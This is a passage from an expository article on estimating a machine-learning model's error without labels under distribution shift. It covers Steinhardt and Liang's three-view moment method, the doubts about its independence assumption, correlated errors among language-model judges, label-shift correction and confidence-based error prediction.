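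4. Put the results into the formula for R.

Suppose classifiers A, B and C from the previous section are three views of a single model, and each gives a score of 2 to the class it votes for and 0 to the other. On the original data they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose also that after a shift each is right only 60% of the time.

| | Original data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| E[A], from unlabeled data | 5.08 | 4.65 |
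| Average total score of the true class, from moments | 4.80 | 3.60 |
| Risk (the difference) | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Loss implied by the model's own confidence | 0.19 | 0.27 |

After the shift, the model's log loss is higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving both classes a probability of one half. Its confidence barely changes, but the moments do change, because the three votes agree much less often. The votes in this example are discrete, but the calculation uses only averages, so it would work equally well for scores with any distribution.

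### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 gives the number of unlabeled examples that the method needs. To estimate the π_j and the M_v to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from the order of the classes, it is enough to have

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) × log(2/δ)/ε²

examples, where "poly" stands for some polynomial. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. The dependence on the number of classes k is roughly cubic in practice, according to Steinhardt and Liang's preprint. The frequency of the rarest class, π_min, matters because examples of that class take a long time to turn up. The average of the summed squared scores, τ, measures how much the loss varies. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, on how the developers trained it, or on how far p∗ is from the training distribution.

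The remaining quantity, λ, measures how well the scores separate the classes. It is the smallest singular value among the three matrices M_v, and it is zero when the class means in any view fail the rank condition from the previous section. In the example, λ is 0.8 on the original data and 0.4 after the shift. The smallest pairwise average of the votes falls from 0.24 to 0.04, so estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 62,000 examples instead of about 1,600.

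Risk estimation can work in only some of the cases where prediction fails. The method can assess a model that has become inaccurate, but not one whose scores no longer carry any information about y. In that case the class frequencies could be anything, and Steinhardt and Liang note that no method could estimate the risk. The data would still show a sign of the problem, because the three views would agree no more often than expected by chance.

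### Swapped labels

Suppose a model learns to tell images of 0 from images of 1, and in use nothing changes except that people exchange the two names. The images look exactly as before, so no method can detect the change without labels. For this reason, step 3 of the algorithm picks the matching with the lowest risk. Steinhardt and Liang call the result the optimistic risk,

R̃ = min over σ of E[L(x, σ(y))],

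where σ runs over all ways of reassigning the class names. It equals the true risk if, on average within each class, the model's loss is lowest for the correct label.

When this condition fails, the method always underestimates the risk. If the classes are equally common and the three classifiers are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they produce the same votes as in the first column of the table. The estimate is again 0.28, but the true risk is 3.88.

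Outside information can show whether the labels are swapped. Balasubramanian and colleagues only need to know which class is more common, although a shift could change that too. A few labels are safer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports simulations in which a language model judges items and a statistical model estimates the share that are truly positive. In one setting, the true share was 30% and the language model accepted negative items more often than positive ones. The estimate made without labels was 30 percentage points too high, most of the way to the 70% that swapped labels would give. Labeling a tenth of the items removed nearly all of the bias.

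### Learning from a seed model

If developers can estimate the risk of any model, they can also search for a model with low estimated risk. Steinhardt and Liang start from a seed model, which may be inaccurate as long as its optimistic risk equals its true risk. They use it only to match the classes to their correct names. The seed model can come from a few labeled examples or from training on a related distribution.

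In logistic regression, each score is linear in the parameters θ, so the risk is

R(θ) = E[A(θ; x)] − ⟨θ, φ̄⟩,

where φ̄ is the average of the input features that go with the true label. The labels enter only through φ̄, which the same kind of tensor decomposition can estimate. Minimizing the formula over θ is then a convex problem, with no local optima to get stuck in. If the estimate of φ̄ is off by at most ε and the length of θ is limited to ρ, the resulting risk is within 2ερ of the best possible under that limit. Learning typically takes about d times as many examples as estimating the risk of one model, where d is the number of parameters. The same ratio holds when labels are available.

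The method extends to sequences, such as sentences in which every word needs a label, provided that the true distribution is a hidden Markov model, which gives three views of each label. It also extends to classes with subclasses. For example, some people write a 4 with an open top and others with a closed one, so the parts of an image are correlated even among 4s. In this extension, the views only need to be independent given the subclass, but each view needs additional scores that distinguish the subclasses.

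### The experiment

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each new image, they drew three random images of the same digit and took every third pixel from each, which guarantees three independent views. They then dimmed each pixel by an amount that depended on its distance from the center and on a strength a, which ranged from 0 (no change) to 10. They trained a model on 10,000 images at a = 0 and estimated its risk at other values of a from 10,000 test images.

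The estimates were accurate across the range. Steinhardt and Liang compared them with the error on held-out training data, which is valid only if the distribution hasn't shifted, and with the loss implied by the model's confidence, which is valid only if that confidence is well calibrated.

The results for learning were more mixed. With the original model as the seed, the adapted model did far better than the unchanged seed under strong dimming, and nearly matched a model trained with labels on the dimmed images. But for small a, it did worse than the seed. Steinhardt and Liang think this was probably because they had a limited number of examples. The seed was already good there, so noise in the estimated moments could easily outweigh any gain. With a seed trained on only 300 labeled images, the method generally did well but was more erratic. The tensor decomposition sometimes gave a bad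 starting point, and in those cases Steinhardt and Liang trained a different seed.

This is good evidence that the mathematics works at realistic sample sizes, but it doesn't show whether real data satisfy the assumption. In an ordinary image of a digit, all the pixels come from the same hand and pen, so a slanted or thick stroke would affect all three views.

### The reviewers' objections

The six conference reviewers of Steinhardt and Liang's paper mostly liked the theory and doubted the assumption that the views are independent. The paper calls its assumptions "surprisingly weak", but one reviewer called this one "rather strong". Another noted that it is stronger than the assumption behind co-training, an older method that uses two views. A third compared it, for logistic regression, to the assumption of naive Bayes that all inputs are independent given the class, "which almost never holds".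 This comparison goes a little too far, because inputs within a view may depend on each other. But the same reviewer also wanted experiments on more than one dataset and a test of what happens when the assumption fails, and the published paper has neither.

Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that the three-view assumption is the most restrictive part of their framework, and that it is inappropriate if the views are not completely independent. They also say that they make stronger independence assumptions than earlier multi-view methods, but in exchange they do not need to assume covariate shift or low noise in the data.

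### Can the assumption be tested?

Two of the reviewers asked how anyone could check the assumption. Walter and Irwig (1988) give a count that partly answers this for classifiers with two possible outputs, in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of medical statistics. Three classifiers have seven unknowns, and R classifiers have 2R + 1. The votes of R classifiers have 2^R possible combinations, whose probabilities sum to one, so the data supply 2^R − 1 free numbers.

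| Classifiers | Unknowns | Free probabilities | Left over for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | None (two too few) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

With three classifiers, estimating the error rates uses all the information in the votes, leaving none to check the independence assumption. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Under independence, the radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases, which makes the second look the least accurate. But the same data are consistent with the first and third making correlated errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for three tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional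 independence fails.

A fourth classifier leaves six numbers left over for a goodness-of-fit test. More classes also help. Three classifiers that each choose among ten digits give 999 free probabilities for 279 unknowns, so the fit could be tested in Steinhardt and Liang's own setting. They minimized the mismatch between the measured and fitted moments, and a large remaining mismatch would have been a warning, much like a large value of Hansen's J-statistic, but they don't report using it this way.

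Passing such a test would not guarantee that the error estimate is right. A good fit shows that some hidden variable makes the votes independent, but that variable need not be the label. Suppose four classifiers are meant to tell boats from trucks, but all of them respond to whether the background is water or road. Each identifies the background correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. In the new data, half of the boats are on trailers and half of the trucks are on ferries. The votes fit the model perfectly and the estimated accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy is 50%. Adding more classifiers of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a few dozen labels would.

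### Two open questions

Steinhardt and Liang end with two questions. One is whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound on the risk, even though they can't determine it exactly. A simple case suggests they might be. The votes of classifiers A and B had an average product of 0.48, which is (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1) for accuracies p_A and p_B. Neither factor can exceed 1, so if both classifiers beat chance, each factor is at least 0.48 and each accuracy is at least 74%. This argument relies on each classifier being equally accurate on both classes, and does not cover continuous losses.

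The other question is whether one can still estimate the risk when the views are somewhat dependent, and how the number of views needed grows with the dependence. Steinhardt and Liang were optimistic, because many slightly dependent views would add up to the bell curves that Balasubramanian and colleagues rely on. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) raised the same concern at the end of their Future of Life Institute workshop talk, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, asking "Can we weaken the assumptions?"

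## Later work on dependent errors and other assumptions

Since 2016, researchers have tried to weaken the independence assumption in two ways. Some keep the moment equations but allow the signals to share errors. Others replace independence with an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

### A bias that more data does not remove

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how much error comes from ignoring dependence. They consider m sources that vote on a hidden label, where d pairs of sources have dependent errors that the model leaves out. They estimate each source's accuracy with Fu and colleagues' triplet formula, picking the other two members of the triplet at random. Triplets that contain a dependent pair give biased estimates, so as the unlabeled data grow, the sampling noise disappears but a bias of order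 d/m remains. Labeled data avoid this bias because they let us count a source's mistakes directly.

The proposed correction computes the estimate for every possible triplet and takes the median. In the earlier example with three classifiers, shared errors between A and B raised A's estimated accuracy from 90% to 94.7%. Any triplet that contains both A and B produces the same overestimate. With six classifiers, A belongs to ten triplets, and B is in four of them. Six estimates are therefore 90% and four are 94.7%, so the median is correct, while the mean would be 91.9%. With only five classifiers, B is in half of A's triplets, so the median is also too high.

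This is why Chen and colleagues' proof requires more than five sources. It also requires d to be less than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4, each source to depend on at most one other, and enough data to tell good estimates from bad ones. If a large block of sources shares the same errors, the bad estimates can outnumber the good ones.

Chen and colleagues tried the correction on 40,000 film reviews, using simple rules that voted on whether a review was positive based on certain words in it. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed positives and false alarms and are at best 100. Labels inferred without any ground truth scored 64.81, and the median correction raised this to 68.12. With true labels for all 40,000 reviews, the score was 71.79. About half of the gap remained after the correction, probably because real rules have many small dependencies instead of a few large ones.

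Just 120 labeled reviews, with no unlabeled ones, gave a score of 68.92, which was higher than the corrected score from 40,000 unlabeled reviews. Combining the labeled and unlabeled reviews gave 69.64. In simulations where the independence assumption held, however, a labeled example was worth fewer than five unlabeled ones.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers now often use language models as judges of other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A panel of several judges is meant to provide independent views, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

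| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since many models will pick the same plausible wrong answer, but it still violates conditional independence. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they had nothing obvious in common. Choosing more accurate models for a panel can therefore make the independence assumption less accurate.

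Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Guneet Kohli put a number on the loss. If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

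k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For his nine judges ρ was 0.391, which gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

One could instead model the shared error, but that requires assumptions too. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) models each judge's score as the sum of the true quality, an error common to all judges, and an error specific to that judge. He wants to find out whether an outside reference set, such as human ratings, shares the common error. The model implies that every pair of judges has the same covariance, and he checks this with a pre-test whose statistic grows as the covariances differ more.

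Sunkavalli tried the pre-test on two real panels, and both panels failed it. For three people rating 431 stories, the statistic was 0.589 against a threshold of 0.247. For six language models from six providers, judging 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, it was 0.175 against 0.064. Ignoring the second failure would have led to misleading estimates. He built three artificial reference sets whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' common error, and the estimator returned 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, the last of which is impossible for a correlation.

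The failures on two panels are limited evidence, and they count against this particular model rather than conditional independence in general. The six language models differed widely in how closely their scores followed true quality, which is enough to make the covariances unequal. The pre-test also misses some harmful errors. If one prompt template biases all the judges equally, no statistic computed from the panel alone can separate that bias from the common error.

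### CARE: finding three views among dependent judges

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use tensor decomposition on a panel whose judges are not independent. They assume that the scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on confounders, hidden variables such as length or style that influence several judges at once. Judges may also depend on each other directly, as long as most pairs do not. The main version, CARE-Tensor, works as follows when quality Q and a single confounder C each have two values:

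1. Compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, and split it into S − L. The matrix S has few nonzero entries, which show the judges that depend on each other directly. The matrix L has low rank and captures the influence of the hidden variables.
2. Use S to sort the judges into three groups, with no direct dependence between groups. These groups serve as the three views.
3. Average the products of scores from the three groups over all answers. This gives the three-way table

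   T = Σ π_qc μ⁽¹⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽²⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽³⁾_qc,

   where the sum runs over the four combinations of Q and C, π_qc is the frequency of a combination, and each μ_qc holds one group's average scores for it.
4. Decompose T to recover the frequencies and average scores.
5. Decide which combinations stand for high quality, then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each answer is good.

The views now have to be independent only given both Q and C. This adds classes to restore independence, as with the mild and severe cases of a disease, but it makes the rank condition more demanding. In the form given earlier, the condition requires at least four judges in each group, because four vectors with fewer than four entries cannot be linearly independent. Weaker conditions can suffice, and Zhao and colleagues used between 11 and 20 judges.

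Step 5 is the weak point because the moments show that there are hidden variables, but not which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared across the judges. If length affects most judges' scores more than quality does, the method could label length as quality, much as the classifiers in the boat and truck example measured the background. A small set of human ratings can identify which variable is quality.

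A second version, CARE-SVD, is meant for continuous scores that follow bell curves. The third moments of such scores carry no information, so the method can use only pairwise averages. The rotation problem therefore returns, and the method needs extra assumptions about how the hidden variables affect the judges. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, measured against human labels, on six datasets of classifications and preferences.

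| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |

On PKU-BETTER, where judges choose the better of two answers, Dawid and Skene's model does 15 points worse than majority vote. One likely reason is that it treats agreement within a group of similar judges as evidence of accuracy and gives that group too much weight. CARE-Tensor beats majority vote on all six datasets. CARE-SVD does worse than majority vote on three, and its accuracy on SHP is barely better than chance. On six other datasets, where judges gave numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time. The choice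 of version matters, and a user without labels has to choose based on the type of data alone.

These studies use the same mathematics as Steinhardt and Liang, or test the assumption behind it, but they mostly study independence rather than distributional shift. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mainly want better labels for a fixed dataset. CARE's closest test of a shift uses fake answers designed to fool the judges. Majority vote accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor had a false-positive rate above 40% for two of the other five fake answers.

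Another approach is to assume nothing about dependence between errors and accept a weaker conclusion. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be right. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers and disagree on 30. They must have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. An alarm based on this reasoning needs no labels and gives no false positives, however correlated the errors are. But it cannot identify the worse judge or detect when both judges are wrong about the same answer.

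### Label shift

Developers who still have labeled training data don't need three views if they assume that part of the old distribution stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, does not. Amodei and colleagues mentioned this assumption in 2016. It suits problems in which the label causes the input. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

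Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, turned this into what they call a "method-of-moments approach". If p(x|y) is fixed, so is the probability that a given classifier predicts class i when the true class is j. Writing p for the training distribution, q for the new one and ŷ for the prediction, this gives

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) w_j, with w_j = q(y = j)/p(y = j).

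The left side is the share of new examples that the classifier puts in class i, so computing it requires no labels. The classifier's confusion matrix, with entries p(ŷ = i, y = j), is estimated from held-out labeled training data. With k classes, there are k linear equations for the k unknown ratios w_j.

Suppose 10% of the X-rays in the original data show pneumonia, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. It then flags 12.5% of all X-rays and is wrong on 6.5%. Months later it flags 50%. The equations are

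0.080 w_sick + 0.045 w_healthy = 0.50,

0.020 w_sick + 0.855 w_healthy = 0.50,

and the solution is w_sick = 6 and w_healthy = 0.44. Pneumonia has therefore risen from 10% to 60% of cases. Weighting the original errors by these ratios gives the new error rate, which is 14%. Donmez and colleagues solved a similar equation in the other direction, starting from known class frequencies to find an unknown accuracy.

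The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the classifier cannot distinguish two classes. Developers can check this before deployment. Every class in the new data must also appear in the training data. Like the regression model, this one is partially specified, because it assumes no particular form for p(x|y). It can also be over-identified by adding a second classifier, which gives a second set of equations for the same ratios. If the two solutions clearly differ, p(x|y) must have changed.

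### No method works for every shift

The answer of 14% depends on label shift being the right explanation for the rise in flags. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we know only whether each X-ray was flagged. At least three explanations then fit the rise.

| Why the classifier flags 50% | Share of patients who are ill | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: more patients are ill | 60% | 14% |
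| Covariate shift: a flag means the same as before | 33% | 19% |
| A new scanner misleads the classifier | 10% | At least 40% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. Even if we know the training distribution and the distribution of the new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift determine p∗(y|x) uniquely, so no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly argues that more unlabeled inputs help us estimate the input distribution more precisely but cannot reveal how the labels arise.

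Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor. This is compatible with Amodei and colleagues' hope that risk estimation can work where prediction fails. In the loud factory, our assumptions may determine p∗(y|x), and therefore the error rate, even if several words remain about equally likely. The theorem rules out a method that needs no assumptions, but Steinhardt and Liang's method makes a strong assumption.

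### Judging a model from its own behavior

Most recent methods make no explicit assumption about the shift and rely on regularities that seem to hold in practice. Garg and colleagues' method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out training examples below it equals the model's error rate on them. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new examples below that threshold. For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of the held-out data, the threshold is set so that 10% of those examples fall below it. If 25% of the new examples fall below it, the predicted error rate is 25%. Across many image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method fails if the model stays confident while making more mistakes.

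Steinhardt's own group also moved away from the three views. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2022) labels the new inputs with the model's own predictions, trains a fresh copy of the original pre-trained network on these labels, and measures how far the copy's parameters are from those of a reference network trained on the original data. If the new inputs have little in common with the old ones, less of what the model learned carries over, and the distance is larger.

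On corrupted versions of CIFAR100, a standard set of small images, this distance explained 97% of the variation in true error between datasets, compared with 94% for Garg and colleagues' method. On a language task, the figures were 60% and 52%. The advantage came mainly from severe shifts, where methods based on confidence tend to underestimate the error. It was also the only method tested that had some success on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

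The method works poorly with fewer than about 1,000 unlabeled examples. It also produces a distance rather than an error rate, so users need some labeled shifted data to convert the distance into an error rate. Yu and colleagues relate the distance to an error bound only for linear models, under further assumptions. Steinhardt thought the jury was "very much still out" on whether anyone could detect such failures reliably in general, although the result had made him more optimistic.

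By 2021 the moment-based proposal had dropped out of at least one prominent agenda. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) describe *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a revised and expanded collection of problems, five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both papers. The newer paper's research directions still include making models' confidence accurate on unfamiliar data and detecting distributional shift, but not partially specified models or the method of moments.

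Work on estimating accuracy without labels has continued, mostly with the newer methods. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class, because networks are often especially overconfident when some classes are rare. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most such research still relies on strong assumptions about the source of the shift, and considers cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound that allows for changes in variables that a language model cannot observe in the text.

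Dependent errors also matter for some of these methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines a model's predictions with those of a large outside model and uses the result in place of the missing labels. This improved on earlier methods across a range of datasets. But the method will count a mistake as correct if both models make it, and Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models share the most mistakes.
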